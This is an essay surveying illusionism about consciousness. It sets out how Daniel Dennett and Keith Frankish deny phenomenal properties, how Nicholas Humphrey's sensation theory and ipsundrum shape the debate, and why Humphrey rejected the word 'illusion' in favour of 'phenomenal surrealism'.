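# Nicholas Humphrey and illusionism about consciousness: agreement and dispute with Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish

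## What do Dennett and Frankish mean when they call consciousness an illusion?

Illusionism is the view in philosophy of mind that conscious experiences only seem to have private, indescribable feels, and that a science of consciousness should explain why they seem to have them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for this view for more than three decades. The philosopher Keith Frankish gave it its present name in 2016, in an article that appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* with seventeen commentaries. In one of the commentaries, Nicholas Humphrey, a psychologist whose theory of sensation illusionists draw on, rejected the word "illusion". Whether he also disagreed with the view itself depends on what Dennett and Frankish deny, which is less than people tend to assume when they first hear that consciousness is an illusion.

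### Seeing yellow

When you look at a yellow dress, light bounces off the cloth, cells in your eyes respond, and your brain sorts the signals so that you can name the colour or pick out a lemon that matches it. All of this looks like ordinary biology. But there also seems to be the yellowness itself, the way the colour looks to you, which you could not describe to someone blind from birth. Philosophers call such qualities, including the painfulness of pain, *phenomenal properties* or *qualia*. *Phenomenal consciousness* is the felt side of experience that these qualities supposedly make up.

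Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, explains why the idea is so tempting. Odd lighting may fool you about the dress, and a friend may convince you that it is really blue, but nobody can convince you that it does not *seem* yellow. It is then easy to suppose that something in your mind really is yellow, and that you know it directly and cannot be wrong about it. But a physicist who examines the dress finds a surface that reflects certain wavelengths, a neuroscientist who examines your brain finds neurons firing, and neither finds the yellowness. This raises the question of how physical processes could give rise to phenomenal consciousness at all, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the *hard problem*. He distinguished it from the "easy" problems of how the brain discriminates, attends and reports, which will take a great deal of work but no new kind of science.

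### Realists and illusionists

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2016), Frankish sorts the possible responses to consciousness by comparing it with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If somebody seemed to have this power, we might accept it and rewrite physics to make room for it. We might accept it and try to explain it by forces we already know, such as electromagnetism. Or we might suspect a trick and ask how the performer does it.

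Radical realists about consciousness accept that experiences have phenomenal properties and think that no extension of present science will explain them, so we need new physics, or at least new metaphysics. Dualists, who take these properties to be non-physical, are the best-known example. Radical realists have long had difficulty explaining how such properties could cause anything. If physical causes are enough to produce everything you do, a non-physical yellowness does not even cause you to say that something looks yellow. Conservative realists accept phenomenal properties too, but expect cognitive science to explain them as physical properties of the brain. Most physicalists are conservative realists. Illusionists agree with the radicals about how strange phenomenal properties would be, and with the conservatives that science needs no revolution. They conclude that experiences have no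 phenomenal properties.

Many conservative realists accept that introspection misleads us somewhat. They say that phenomenal yellowness is real, but that we are wrong to think it ineffable (impossible to put into words), intrinsic (independent of its relations to anything else) and private. Frankish calls this *weak illusionism*. He himself holds *strong illusionism*, which denies that there is phenomenal yellowness of any sort, physical or non-physical. When he writes "illusionism" without a qualifier, he means the strong view.

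Frankish distinguishes strong from weak illusionism using the *quasi-phenomenal property*, a physical property of an experience that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal yellowness, for example, is whatever property of your brain state, perhaps a very untidy one, usually triggers the introspective representation of felt yellowness. The property itself is neither yellow nor "feely". Strong illusionists hold that introspection only ever detects quasi-phenomenal properties. Weak illusionists have to claim that it detects something more, but Frankish doubts that any feel remains once privacy, ineffability and intrinsicness are taken away. If all that remains is a brain property that makes people believe in feels, weak illusionism has become strong illusionism, just as a psychic who can only create the impression of moving spoons has no psychic powers.

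Balog, in *Illusionism's discontent*, her commentary in the same issue, thinks the conservative realist can meet this challenge. She argues that when you attend to how yellow looks, the concept you use contains the experience itself as a part. That gives you such a direct grasp of the experience that no amount of information about neurons will seem to explain it, even if the experience is a state of neurons. The gap lies in our concepts, so it gives no reason to deny that the feel exists. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to the commentators, answers that this explains at best why a physical feel might strike us as non-physical, and does not explain how a feel could be physical. That is fair, but Balog's account predicts that we would go on feeling puzzled even if physicalism were true, so she will not think she has to supply the missing explanation. They disagree about what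 physicalists may leave unexplained. Frankish concedes as much in his target article when he remarks that some will prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality".

Frankish has two arguments for preferring illusionism. The first comes from Chalmers, who states it without accepting it. If a complete account of the brain could explain why people believe they have feels without mentioning feels, people would believe in them whether or not they existed, so the belief is not evidence that they exist. Similarly, if weather balloons account for every UFO report, the reports give us no reason to believe in UFOs. This argument works only against someone who thinks feels are non-physical, since a conservative realist will say that feels are among the brain states that cause the belief. Frankish's second argument applies to both views. A property that resists physical explanation and can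 be detected from only one vantage point looks like an illusion unless we can rule out error. We cannot rule it out, because we know our experiences only through representations of them, and introspection offers no way to check those representations. Chalmers holds that we are acquainted with feels directly, without representations. Frankish replies that such acquaintance could never influence what we think or say, because thinking and speaking require representations.

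### What illusionists keep

Strong illusionists accept that people see yellow dresses, hear sounds and suffer from toothache, a point discussed in the interview *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (Frankish and Sklutová 2022). Such episodes affect us powerfully, and we naturally talk about how they feel. Frankish denies the theory that they consist in awareness of private mental qualities. Critics often miss this distinction. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) was still answering people who thought he denied consciousness itself and who found the ethical implications alarming.

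Frankish explains seeing yellow without a yellow quale by borrowing Dennett's comparison of consciousness with fame. Many signals enter the brain and fade, but some spread widely, setting off changes in belief, memory, emotion, speech and even heartbeat. Those are the conscious ones. On this view, the experience of yellow is that spread of reactions rather than something further that they produce, just as a celebrity's fame consists in people knowing who she is.

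On this view, phenomenal properties are *intentional objects*, meaning things that a representation is about, whether or not they exist. In an exchange published as *Phenomenal Consciousness*, Frankish compares qualia to ghosts, which are real in the sense that people have beliefs about them. His target article gives a more sympathetic example, in which Lucy sees *King Lear* and says that Lear's anguish was heartbreaking. There was no anguish on the stage, and the actor's gestures were not themselves heartbreaking, but it would be obtuse to correct Lucy, because she is talking about a fictional agony. Everyday talk about the feel of experience works the same way, except that most speakers believe the properties they describe are real.

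Illusionism raises the question of whether we are zombies, which is the philosophers' term for imagined creatures that match us physically but lack phenomenal consciousness. Frankish accepts that we are zombies in this technical sense, but he rejects the usual picture of a zombie as a creature with no inner life. On his view, having an inner life consists in representing one's own experiences to oneself, and a creature with all our introspective machinery would do this just as we do.

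Frankish replaces the hard problem with the *illusion problem*, which is to explain how and why phenomenal properties seem to exist, and so vividly, if they do not. He adds that the introspective representations in the answer must not have phenomenal properties of their own, or the hard problem would arise again for them. So he needs an account of illusion that involves no inner picture. He tells Sklutová that being under the illusion of perceiving something means undergoing the psychological effects that perceiving it would cause, such as beliefs, memories and emotions. (Humphrey and others object that an illusion of feeling would itself be felt.) The illusion problem is at least the kind that psychologists know how to work on, but nobody has solved it. In his reply to the commentators, Frankish admits that illusionists can so far offer only "vague sketches" and still have to explain how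 we come to represent qualities that nothing has.

### Dennett's version

Twenty-five years earlier, in *Qualia Disqualified*, a chapter of his book *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett had already written of qualia, "I am denying that there are any such properties", adding at once that there certainly seem to be some. How can there seem to be a red quality in the mind if there is none? The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke had held that red surfaces have the power to produce an idea of red in us, and Dennett asks what sort of thing this idea is. He thinks our "ideas of red" are like a discussion of purple, which is about a colour but has none itself, rather than like a blue gown, which has one. In his view, they are brain states with the content *red*, and they don't need to be red themselves any more than the word "red" does.

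Dennett illustrates this with an imaginary robot. Somebody shows it a picture of Santa Claus and asks whether the suit is a deeper red than the stripes of the American flag. The robot retrieves its stored record of the flag, where the stripes are labelled 163, reads 172 from the picture, and treats the difference of 9 as "somewhat deeper". It does this without producing anything red inside itself. Dennett claims that people who compare two reds in the mind's eye do the same sort of thing with a far richer stock of associations, and he accepts that if the robot has no qualia, neither do we. The robot does not prove that we lack qualia, and Dennett expects believers in qualia to reply that it lacks exactly what we have. But it does show that a system can compare colours by content alone, so our ability to compare them is no evidence of qualia.

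Elsewhere in the book Dennett calls the way our minds appear to us a *user illusion*, a term from computing. When you drag a file into a folder on a computer screen, nothing inside the machine looks like a file or a folder, but the icons let you control the machine without understanding it. Dennett thinks the items we find in introspection have a similar status. He was still using the phrase in 2021, when he published an article entitled *The User-Illusion of Consciousness*. Balog objects that computer icons do not mislead anybody, since no user believes that files look like their icons. She is right that the analogy is a poor model of error, but it is a better model of how a crude representation can be useful. Dennett himself points out that the analogy is also limited because a computer has a screen and somebody in front of it, and the brain has neither. The brain has only unconscious subsystems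 with restricted access to one another, and the illusion appears in the resulting judgements.

Dennett (2003), in *Explaining the 'Magic' of Consciousness*, compares attitudes to consciousness with attitudes to stage magic. People use "real magic" to mean the kind that nobody can do, and dismiss what performers actually do as mere tricks. Dennett suspects that many people likewise refuse to count anything explicable as real consciousness. He also describes Ralph Hull, a card magician who baffled his colleagues for years with "The Tuned Deck". Hull misled them with the word "The", which implied a single trick, when he was performing several familiar ones and switching whenever they tested for one of them. Dennett suggests that Chalmers unintentionally did something similar when he announced "the" hard problem, and that there may be nothing behind the name except the large collection of easy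 problems. Dennett says that he cannot prove this and that Chalmers cannot disprove it.

Neither side has proof, so it matters which hypothesis investigators try first. As Frankish summarises it, Dennett's 2016 commentary, *Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness*, argues that we should thoroughly explore the mundane possibility of illusion before turning to exotic theories, especially those that make few testable predictions. This is good advice when everyone agrees on what needs explaining, but realists say there is no such agreement here. They hold that the feel is itself the datum, and that a theory explaining only why people believe in it leaves out what needed explaining. Frankish replies that what needs explaining is the thing we ordinarily call conscious experience, and that whether it involves feels is an open question. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel partly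 supports him in a commentary that defines consciousness by example, as the most obvious feature that emotions, dreams and sensory experiences share and that the release of growth hormone lacks. Frankish accepts that consciousness in this sense exists, and recommends the definition to both sides as a neutral starting point.

### The car that changes colour

Even if the default argument succeeds, the idea of qualia could still be a coherent rival. Dennett uses change blindness to challenge the idea itself. In a typical experiment, a computer shows a photograph for a fraction of a second, then a blank grey field, then the photograph with one thing altered, and repeats the sequence. Viewers often fail to notice even large changes.

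Frankish discusses a picture of a street scene in which a car changes from red to green while you are looking, without your noticing. The light entering your eyes has changed, and so has the early processing in your brain. Did your qualia change too? If you say yes, then you were wrong about your own qualia, and for all you know they shift all the time without your noticing. If you say no, and hold that the car's quale stayed red until you noticed the switch, then your qualia depend on your judgements. But qualia were meant to explain how we notice colours, and they can't do that if they change only after we notice. If you say you do not know, Dennett asks what could settle the question, since only you could tell and you have already said that you can't.

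This damages some realist positions more than others. A conservative realist, who has already given up the claim that introspection is infallible, can say that the quale changed and you missed it. Realists can also point out that in many of these experiments the viewer was not attending to the object that changed, so perhaps its colour was never a definite part of the experience. Neither reply is absurd, but each gives up part of what made qualia look undeniable in the yellow dress example, where the quality was supposed to exist independently of your judgement and also be something you could not get wrong.

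### A caricature and a mistake

Frankish gave his most careful statement of what he means by "illusion" in reply to a friendly critic, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. Graziano holds that we think we are conscious because the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. In his commentary, he objected that "illusion" suggests that nothing is there, when the model tracks a real process and helps to control it. He preferred "caricature". Frankish agreed, and acknowledged that illusionists had been using "illusion" for two things.

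The illusion has two parts. The first is a caricature that the brain makes of its own reactions. When you see yellow, your brain monitors these reactions and represents them in outline. The outline is crude and in that sense illusory, but it is good enough for recognising the experience again, comparing it with orange, and telling others how a thing affected you, so that they can avoid a bitter fruit, for example. The second part is the false judgement that introspection has put us in touch with a simple, intrinsic feel. We make this judgement because the caricature leaves out so much that a complicated pattern of reactions looks like a single quality with no parts. Frankish calls phenomenal consciousness "a theoretical illusion built on an introspective caricature".

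The philosopher Pete Mandik doubted that the judgement is common enough to count as an illusion, since most people outside philosophy departments find their experiences ordinary. Frankish conceded that people don't make the judgement just by looking inward. They first need some familiarity with the usual puzzles, such as where the colour of an after-image is located. After that, he says, they make the mistake reliably, much as only people who already have a rough idea of probability fall for the Monty Hall puzzle. This brings him closer to Dennett, who in a 2018 exchange with the philosopher Galen Strawson, *Magic, Illusions, and Zombies*, called our supposed direct acquaintance with qualia "a philosopher's illusion".

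Dennett and Frankish differ mostly in emphasis. Dennett thinks the notion of a quale is a mess that produces only confusion, and his robot and change-blindness cases are meant to make the reader lose patience with it. Frankish thinks the notion may not be fully coherent but has enough content to make it worth saying that qualia don't exist, and he admits that his target article made too little of the incoherence charge. He also puts the case more mildly than Dennett, for what he calls tactical reasons. Frankish lays out the theoretical options in advance, but Dennett warns that nobody can draw up such a list before doing the detailed empirical work. Both reject an inner spectator, but Dennett stresses that there is no display inside the head either. Frankish leaves room for something like a display, namely activity that the brain generates, monitors and then misdescribes to itself, which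 is how he reads Humphrey's theory.

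## How does Humphrey explain the feel of experience, and what do illusionists take from him?

Humphrey's theory grew out of laboratory work on vision. As a young researcher, he studied a monkey that learned to find her way about by sight after losing most of the brain area that sight normally depends on. He came to think that perceiving a thing is separate from having a visual feeling, and he based most of his later claims about consciousness on this distinction. Illusionists have borrowed a good deal from him, but they have made less use of this distinction than one might expect.

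### Sensation and perception

Humphrey (2000) distinguishes two things that change when a red screen you are looking at turns blue. *Sensation* is what is happening to you, at your eyes, and how you feel about it. *Perception* is what you take the screen to be like. In his view, only sensation has a feel. He borrows the distinction from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who said that when we smell a rose we feel the sweetness in our nostrils and also perceive that there is a rose.

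Many people reject the idea that visual sensations represent events at the eye. The philosopher Robert van Gulick objected that the red of a Coke can seems to be out there on the can. In his answer to van Gulick and other commentators, *In Reply*, Humphrey agrees that it usually seems so, but asks van Gulick to walk up to the can until he sees only a red blur. The can has not changed, so Humphrey concludes that the change is in the image at van Gulick's eyes. Visual sensations also shift when you press on your eyeball, as you would expect if they represented events at the eye. An opponent can accept all this and say that perception itself keeps track of how things look from the perceiver's position. To show that sensation and perception are separate processes, Humphrey needs cases in which one occurs without the other.

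Humphrey's best-known case is Helen, a rhesus monkey. Surgeons had removed almost all of her striate cortex (the primary visual cortex), the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes. *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* (Humphrey, 1974) reports that over eight years of study she regained an effective but limited ability to guide her movements by sight. Early on she seemed not to realise that she was using her eyes. After Humphrey trained her to reach for a flashing light on the end of a stick in the dark, she immediately reached for a clicking loudspeaker on a stick as well. When he put the two close together, she sometimes reached between them. Humphrey thinks she had perception without sensation, and that sensation normally tells us which sense we are using.

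Helen could not say whether seeing felt like anything to her, and a monkey with normal sight might also treat flashing and clicking objects alike at first. Humphrey later wrote that anyone watching her would have thought her perception almost back to normal, but his 1974 paper describes a permanent loss of "focal vision", the kind we use to examine and identify things. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage*, a later study of another macaque, notes that Helen could not recognise faces or food. Her case therefore shows that an animal can navigate by sight with very little V1, but not that perception stays intact when feeling is lost.

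People with damage to V1 often insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some can locate objects there or name their colours when researchers press them to guess. This ability is called *blindsight*. Humphrey pairs it with certain cases of colour agnosia, in which patients still experience colours fully but cannot judge what colour a thing is. If feeling and judging can each occur without the other, they are unlikely to be successive stages of a single process, a possibility van Gulick had suggested.

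This is a better argument than any based on Helen, but it has a gap. Some signals from the eye reach other visual areas by routes that bypass V1, so blindsight may depend on these routes and be poor evidence of how we normally identify things. The patients' reports are also not clear-cut. Humphrey mentions that some patients say it is "like something" to detect an object in the blind field. He suggests that they feel their own plan to grasp it beginning to form. A sceptic will say that the patients have dim visual experiences but hesitate to call them seeing.

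*Lasting Effects of Early Blindness* (Ackroyd, Humphrey and Warrington, 1974) describes H.D., a woman who had been blind since childhood and had an eye operation in her twenties. Marcinčinová (2024), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention*, recounts that H.D. began to recover the ability to guide herself by sight, but kept insisting that she was blind and became depressed. Humphrey later proposed that her visual cortex no longer worked, so that the operation gave her perception without sensation, and that she missed what mattered most about seeing.

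H.D.'s case is important to Humphrey because it suggests that people value the feel of experience for its own sake. But the operation only partly restored her sight, so she had reason to be disappointed whether or not her restored sight had a feel. The psychologist Richard Gregory had earlier studied a man known as S.B., who gained his sight at fifty-two. S.B. plainly did have visual experiences, and he became depressed too.

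### From a wriggle to an ipsundrum

Separating sensation from perception still leaves the question of why sensation feels like anything. Humphrey thinks explaining this looks hopeless partly because of how we describe feels and brain activity. An equation in physics cannot have an energy on one side and a momentum on the other. Similarly, "the feel of red" and "activity in this patch of cortex" do not look like the same kind of thing, and more brain scans will not change that. He therefore redescribes feels as something a brain could do.

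Humphrey says that when your hand hurts, you are actively responding to what is happening there, and the pain you experience is your reading of your own response. He calls this activity "paining", and says that someone looking at a red screen is "feeling redly" about it. His general word for the response is *sentition*. In support, he compares a pain with a wave of the hand. Because you are the one waving, you know directly that the wave is yours, that it involves a particular part of you, that it is happening now, and that it differs in kind from a smile. He thinks you know the same things about a pain for the same reason.

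The rest of the theory is about how such responses evolved. It begins with something like an amoeba in an ancient sea. The creature wriggles one way when salt touches its skin and another way when red light falls on it, because natural selection has favoured a suitable response to each. In its descendants, sensory signals travel to a simple brain, which sends back a command to wriggle. At this stage the creature feels nothing, and Humphrey has assumed only that simple organisms respond differently to different stimuli, which is uncontroversial.

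As the animal's life becomes more complicated, it benefits from a record of what is touching it and whether that is good or bad. Its command to wriggle already reflects where the stimulus is, what sort it is and what to do about it, so part of the brain starts to read that command instead of analysing the incoming signals afresh. This is a reasonable guess, because brains do keep copies of their own motor commands, which help an animal distinguish its own movements from movements in the world. But it is unknown whether any animal first used such copies to find out what a stimulus meant. In Humphrey's story, perception develops alongside this as a separate analysis of what the same signals indicate about the world outside.

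Eventually wriggling at the point of contact stops being useful. The animal still needs the information, so it has to keep issuing the commands without carrying them out. Humphrey proposes that over many generations the commands stopped further and further short of the skin along the sensory nerve, until they ended within the brain, on its map of the body's surface. He calls this *privatisation*, and it is much more speculative. Fossils could not record it, and finding feedback in a living brain would not confirm it, because brains have many feedback connections that have nothing to do with these early movements.

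An animal's response had always altered the stimulus that provoked it, but the circuit through the body was too slow for this to have interesting effects. The path inside the brain is shorter, so the commands start to act on the signals that give rise to them, and the activity partly sustains itself. Humphrey thinks this stretches each sensation into a "thick moment", and compares it to a piano note played with the sustaining pedal down. In later versions the loop settles into an *attractor*, a pattern that a system returns to after small disturbances. In his 2011 book *Soul Dust*, Humphrey calls the resulting pattern the *ipsundrum*, meaning self-sustaining brain activity that its subject reads as having a mysterious feel. Attractors are familiar from models of neural networks, but nobody has identified this one in a brain.

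Humphrey also changed his mind about natural selection. In 2000 he held that once the responses had moved inside the brain, selection could no longer shape them or the feels based on them, though they might drift a little while still showing their ancestry. In the later theory, as Closer To Truth's *Humphrey's Mental Representations and Brain Attractors* summarises it, selection continued to refine and stabilise the loops because the animal benefited from having a phenomenal self. This is a large revision because it commits him to saying how a phenomenal self benefited the animal.

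The commentators in 2000 had a more basic doubt about whether the processes Humphrey described would produce any feeling at all. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad said he could easily build self-sustaining loops of the kind Humphrey described, and asked whether they would "quicken with the light of consciousness". The philosopher Andy Clark asked why knowing that you are the author of a response should feel like anything, any more than knowing that Paris is the capital of France does. Humphrey replied that knowledge has nothing to do with it, because being the author of the right kind of response simply is feeling. He admitted he still needed to give a technical account of authorship.

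That reply leaves Clark's question largely unanswered. One way around the question is to suppose that the loop has no feel at all, but that a creature reading it would take it to have one. Humphrey adopted this idea in *Soul Dust*, and illusionists find it the most useful part of his work.

### The Gregundrum

Gregory, who had studied S.B., also built a wooden object that looks impossible. From one spot, it looks like a solid triangle whose three straight bars all meet at right angles, which no triangle's bars can do. If you step to the side, you see that two of the bars do not meet and that their ends only lined up from the first spot. Humphrey named the object the Gregundrum after its maker, and coined "ipsundrum" to match, from the Latin *ipse*, "self".

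The Gregundrum suits Humphrey's purpose because it is a real wooden object that looks impossible from only one position. In the same way, the ipsundrum would be ordinary brain activity that seems to have impossible properties only to the creature whose brain it is. A neuroscientist examining it from outside would find nothing odd, but the creature cannot view its own brain activity from another position to see how the trick works. Gregory also made his object look impossible on purpose, and Humphrey thinks natural selection shaped our loops to impress us.

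Frankish used the example in 2016 to show that a concept can track a real thing while misdescribing it. Suppose some people had only seen the object from that spot and called it "the impossible triangle". They could use the phrase reliably, agree with one another about it, and notice if somebody took the object away. Their concept would track a piece of wood, even though nothing has the shape they attribute to it. Frankish thinks our concepts of feels track quasi-phenomenal properties but misdescribe them in the same way. This gives him an answer to the conservative realist, who says that if "phenomenal yellowness" reliably picks out a brain state, then phenomenal yellowness exists and is that brain state.

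Realists can reasonably reply that people once thought whales were fish, yet "whale" still referred to whales. Whether talk of feels is more like "whale" or more like "the impossible triangle" depends on how much of the mystery is part of what we mean by a feel, and the wooden Gregundrum cannot settle that. The analogy also has an obvious weakness, because the Gregundrum fools somebody who is looking at it, and nobody looks at an ipsundrum. Frankish deals with this by defining illusions by their psychological effects. Humphrey later had doubts about the analogy himself.

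In the interview with Frankish and Sklutová, Frankish agrees with Humphrey that the illusion comes from monitoring our own reactions to stimuli. But Frankish means the reactions that perception sets off, and his account does not require a separate, ancient response system. Dennett, too, granted only that we need "something like" Humphrey's distinction between sensation and perception. If blindsight turned out to be dim conscious vision, Humphrey would lose much of his evidence, but this would have very little effect on Frankish's account.

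### What the feel is for

Frankish and Humphrey also disagree about whether the illusion is useful. Frankish thinks monitoring our reactions is useful, but he suggests in the interview that the illusion itself may be a "non-functional side effect" of this monitoring. He does not insist on this, and calls Humphrey's alternative "extremely interesting".

Humphrey argues that the feel of experience gives us motives rather than skills. Marcinčinová traces the argument through his books. A creature living in the thick moment enjoys existing, so it wants to go on existing, in addition to any instinct to avoid danger. It acquires a self that seems worth looking after. It also projects its sensations onto things, so that a scent seems to belong to the flowers, which makes the world seem enchanted and worth exploring. Human beings also find in themselves something that appears not to be physical,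 conclude that they have souls, and believe that other people have them too. Humphrey thinks this made people value one another's lives more, and that knowing our own feelings helps us work out what others are thinking. He thinks the "soul niche" in which we now live is largely a product of culture, and that the fear of death is one of its drawbacks.

One objection is that hunger, fear and pain are enough to keep animals alive. Humphrey accepts that an animal with only cognitive consciousness, meaning access to its own mental states without any feel, could have a limited sense of self and a limited understanding of other minds. But he thinks it would lack our interest in being alive. Frankish, however, holds that pain is bad because of the aversion and distress, not the introspective illusion that accompanies them. If Frankish is right, pleasure should also be able to attract us without the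 illusion, and it is unclear what the feel adds.

Humphrey could answer with evidence that creatures explore less, or care less, when the feel is missing. Human blindsight patients provide some evidence of this kind, since they rarely use their blind field spontaneously. But Helen, who had lost nearly all of V1, used her eyes freely. The remaining evidence is H.D., whose depression may have had other causes. Marcinčinová argues that illusionism would be easier to accept if illusionists could explain why the illusion evolved. That may be so, but saying that it evolved as a side effect is also an explanation, and one that currently requires fewer assumptions. The strongest point in Humphrey's favor is that a mere gap in self-knowledge would not obviously produce something that people treasure.

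### Humphrey and Dennett

In his 2000 reply, Humphrey called Dennett "my best ally", and they agreed on most of the fundamentals. Both were materialists who thought that explaining what the brain does would leave nothing else to explain. In *A History of the Mind* (1992), Humphrey had still compared sensory representations to pictures in the brain, but by 2000 he was following Reid in denying that sensations are objects we inspect. On this view, feeling a pain doesn't involve observing an inner item, just as thinking a thought doesn't. Dennett reached a similar conclusion when he argued that brain states can represent red without being red.

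Dennett and Humphrey also agreed that we should ask how consciousness evolved. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2000), his commentary on Humphrey's paper of the same year, Dennett argues that working out the order in which the features of consciousness emerged is a good way to reduce our confusion about it, because puzzling features of living things are often traces of earlier adaptations. Humphrey's private wriggles would be a good example. Dennett later reviewed Humphrey's next book on the subject, *Seeing Red*, for the journal *Brain* in *A Daring Reconnaissance of Red Territory* (2007). In September 2023, in a post that the blog Psybertron quotes, he recommended a lecture by Humphrey as by far the best version of the theory, and described it as "the positive side of illusionism".

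Humphrey was less happy with how Dennett presented their shared view. In the 2000 paper he complained that Dennett had turned sensations into complicated dispositions to behave and speak, which might be defensible but was too far from most people's intuitions to persuade them. He also disliked Dennett's forecast, in his Millennial Lecture, that people would one day "chuckle" over our bafflement about consciousness. Humphrey replied that nobody chuckles at David Hume for failing to understand biological design before Darwin. He found such struggles heroic and tragic, like early attempts on Everest without oxygen. He shared Dennett's confidence that the problem would be solved within a hundred years, perhaps with an answer short enough for a postcard, but wrote that he could not "say that we are there yet."

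## Why did Humphrey reject the word "illusion", and is he still an illusionist?

In May 2015 Humphrey still counted himself an illusionist. In his Scientific American article *Think of Consciousness as Art Created by the Brain*, he wrote that the brain may be putting on a conjuring show that makes people believe in qualities that don't exist. But he had noticed that nobody wants to hear this. The philosopher Mary Midgley answered illusionists by pinching herself, feeling the pain, and in effect telling them not to be daft. Humphrey thought the word "illusion" offended her because it implied that she was some kind of mistake, and he wondered whether she would mind less being told she was a work of art.

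Humphrey preferred the comparison with art because people think of illusions as accidents and errors, and nobody is proud of falling for one. Works of art, by contrast, have makers, can teach us something, and need an audience. The comparison also raised questions for research, such as whether people differ in how strongly their sensations impress them and learn to appreciate sensations as they learn to appreciate paintings. But Humphrey said plainly that he was "sweetening the pill" and was not proposing an alternative to illusionism.

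The following year he gave up the label. *Redder than Red* (2016), his contribution to Frankish's special issue, presents "phenomenal surrealism" as a better description of his view.

### "Redder than Red"

One of Humphrey's complaints is tactical. He says that telling people phenomenal consciousness is an illusion is "bad politics", because they will ignore you or laugh at you. He already had this worry in 2015, and it is no reason to think illusionism is false.

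Humphrey's other complaint is about what sensations do. He holds that when a thorn pierces your skin, your sensation represents objective facts, such as where and when the thorn went in. It also represents how you feel about being pierced, using what he calls, in a passage Frankish quotes, a "paintbox of phenomenal concepts". You could be wrong about where the thorn is, but Humphrey thinks you could not be wrong about the feel. He finds it absurd to suppose that you could experience a feel that "doesn't exist". When the sensation represents you as feeling a certain way, the feel arises with the representation, and "thereby its existence becomes a fact".

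Nobody disputes that you object to the thorn, or that your sensation represents your objection. But a picture of something real can include things that don't exist, as when a painter gives a real bishop a halo, so illusionists can accept both points and still dispute the argument's conclusion. Humphrey therefore needs his further claim that representing a feel is enough to make it exist, and most of his dispute with Frankish is about what he means by that.

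Humphrey uses the word "surrealism" to describe how sensations depict our relation to stimuli. He takes it from Picasso, who used "surreal" for a resemblance that is more real than reality, as Marcinčinová notes. Picasso said one of his sculptures was more like a goat than a real goat is. Humphrey thinks the red of sensation is similarly "redder than red". In the abstract of *Redder than Red*, he denies that sensations misrepresent our relation to stimuli "as something it is not" and says that, if anything, they represent it as "super-real".

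The comparison with Picasso's goat explains well how a distortion can be informative. A sculptor who exaggerates a goat's belly and horns may show what is distinctive about goats. Gallery visitors aren't misled, because they have seen ordinary goats and can tell which parts Picasso exaggerated. But nobody can compare a sensation of red with the nervous activity it depicts, so we can't tell which parts of the sensation are exaggerated, and they could mislead everybody.

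### Frankish's reply

In his reply, Frankish sorts the commentators into advocates, explorers, sceptics and opponents. He puts Humphrey with the sceptics, who have reservations about illusionism but do not reject it outright. Frankish thinks the claim that a feel arises with its representation has two readings.

On the first reading, Humphrey's point resembles Graziano's remark that consciousness is a "useful caricature" of something real. Sensations inform us about our evaluative responses, which are real and complicated patterns of outgoing neural activity, but present them as simple feels, which are fictional. Frankish counts this as illusionism but doesn't think it implies that anything has gone wrong. An accurate readout of a huge number of neurons would not affect you as pain does, just as a stack of sociological reports on parents and children would not affect you as *King Lear* does.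 He compares the brain to a skilled magician, not to a traveller in the desert who hallucinates an oasis.

On the second reading, which would make Humphrey a realist, representing a response creates a new property, a phenomenal feel distinct from the response itself. Frankish admits that some passages support this reading, including one in which Humphrey calls phenomenal properties an "inherent feature" of brain activity.

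Frankish nevertheless prefers the first reading. When Humphrey defends his realism, he insists that our *relation* to stimuli is real. But philosophers usually define phenomenal properties as non-relational, so the reality of the relation doesn't show that they exist. Frankish also suggests that a feel which "arises with the representation" may be just an intentional object, real for the subject as Lear's agony is real within the play. And he points out that surrealist paintings distort reality, however creatively. He suspects that Humphrey is "still an illusionist at heart".

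The weak point in this reply is the abstract, where Humphrey denies that sensations misrepresent anything. On Frankish's first reading, they do misrepresent, because they present a pattern of activity as a simple feel. Graziano was easier to accommodate because he conceded that the brain's model of attention is schematic and leaves much out. Humphrey could make the same concession about sensations and still say that they correctly represent the important thing, which is how much the stimulus matters to you. Frankish thinks introspection could be wrong even about this, by indicating a response that the stimulus never triggered.

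Frankish did not take Humphrey's advice about politics. He says any one-word label would have unfortunate associations, and "magicism" would be worse. He wants to keep a provocative name because he thinks belief in phenomenal properties still leads scientists to ask bad questions, and he would rather say outright that "we don't have phenomenal properties, only representations of them". Humphrey's prediction about ridicule was reasonable, since Frankish has spent years explaining that he doesn't deny consciousness. But the gentler word "surrealism" could leave a reader unsure whether Humphrey believes in phenomenal properties, as it did Frankish.

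### Does representing a feel make it real?

Another commentary in the same issue, *Illusionism and the Epistemological Problems Facing Phenomenal Realism* (Ross, 2016), offers a way to test the second reading. Ross argues that the facts about a real property hold whatever anybody believes about them. A realist about feels must therefore accept that you could be mistaken about how your current experience feels, however closely you attend to it. By her criterion, a view on which beliefs about an experience help determine its feel is a form of illusionism, whatever its holder calls it.

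Such a mistake is surprisingly hard to describe. Chalmers tried with the example of Nancy, who attends to a patch of red in her experience and takes it to be uniform, although the left side is a slightly different shade from the right. In his first version, Nancy was accurately perceiving a square painted in two shades. Ross objects that we can measure the paint but not the experience, so if the experience seems uniform to Nancy, only Chalmers's stipulation makes it two-toned. When Chalmers republished the example, he dropped the word that tied her experience to the square. Chalmers also says that Nancy is not attending closely. But a realist has to allow that she could be wrong even if she were attending closely, and Ross thinks this would put us at an awkward distance from our own experience.

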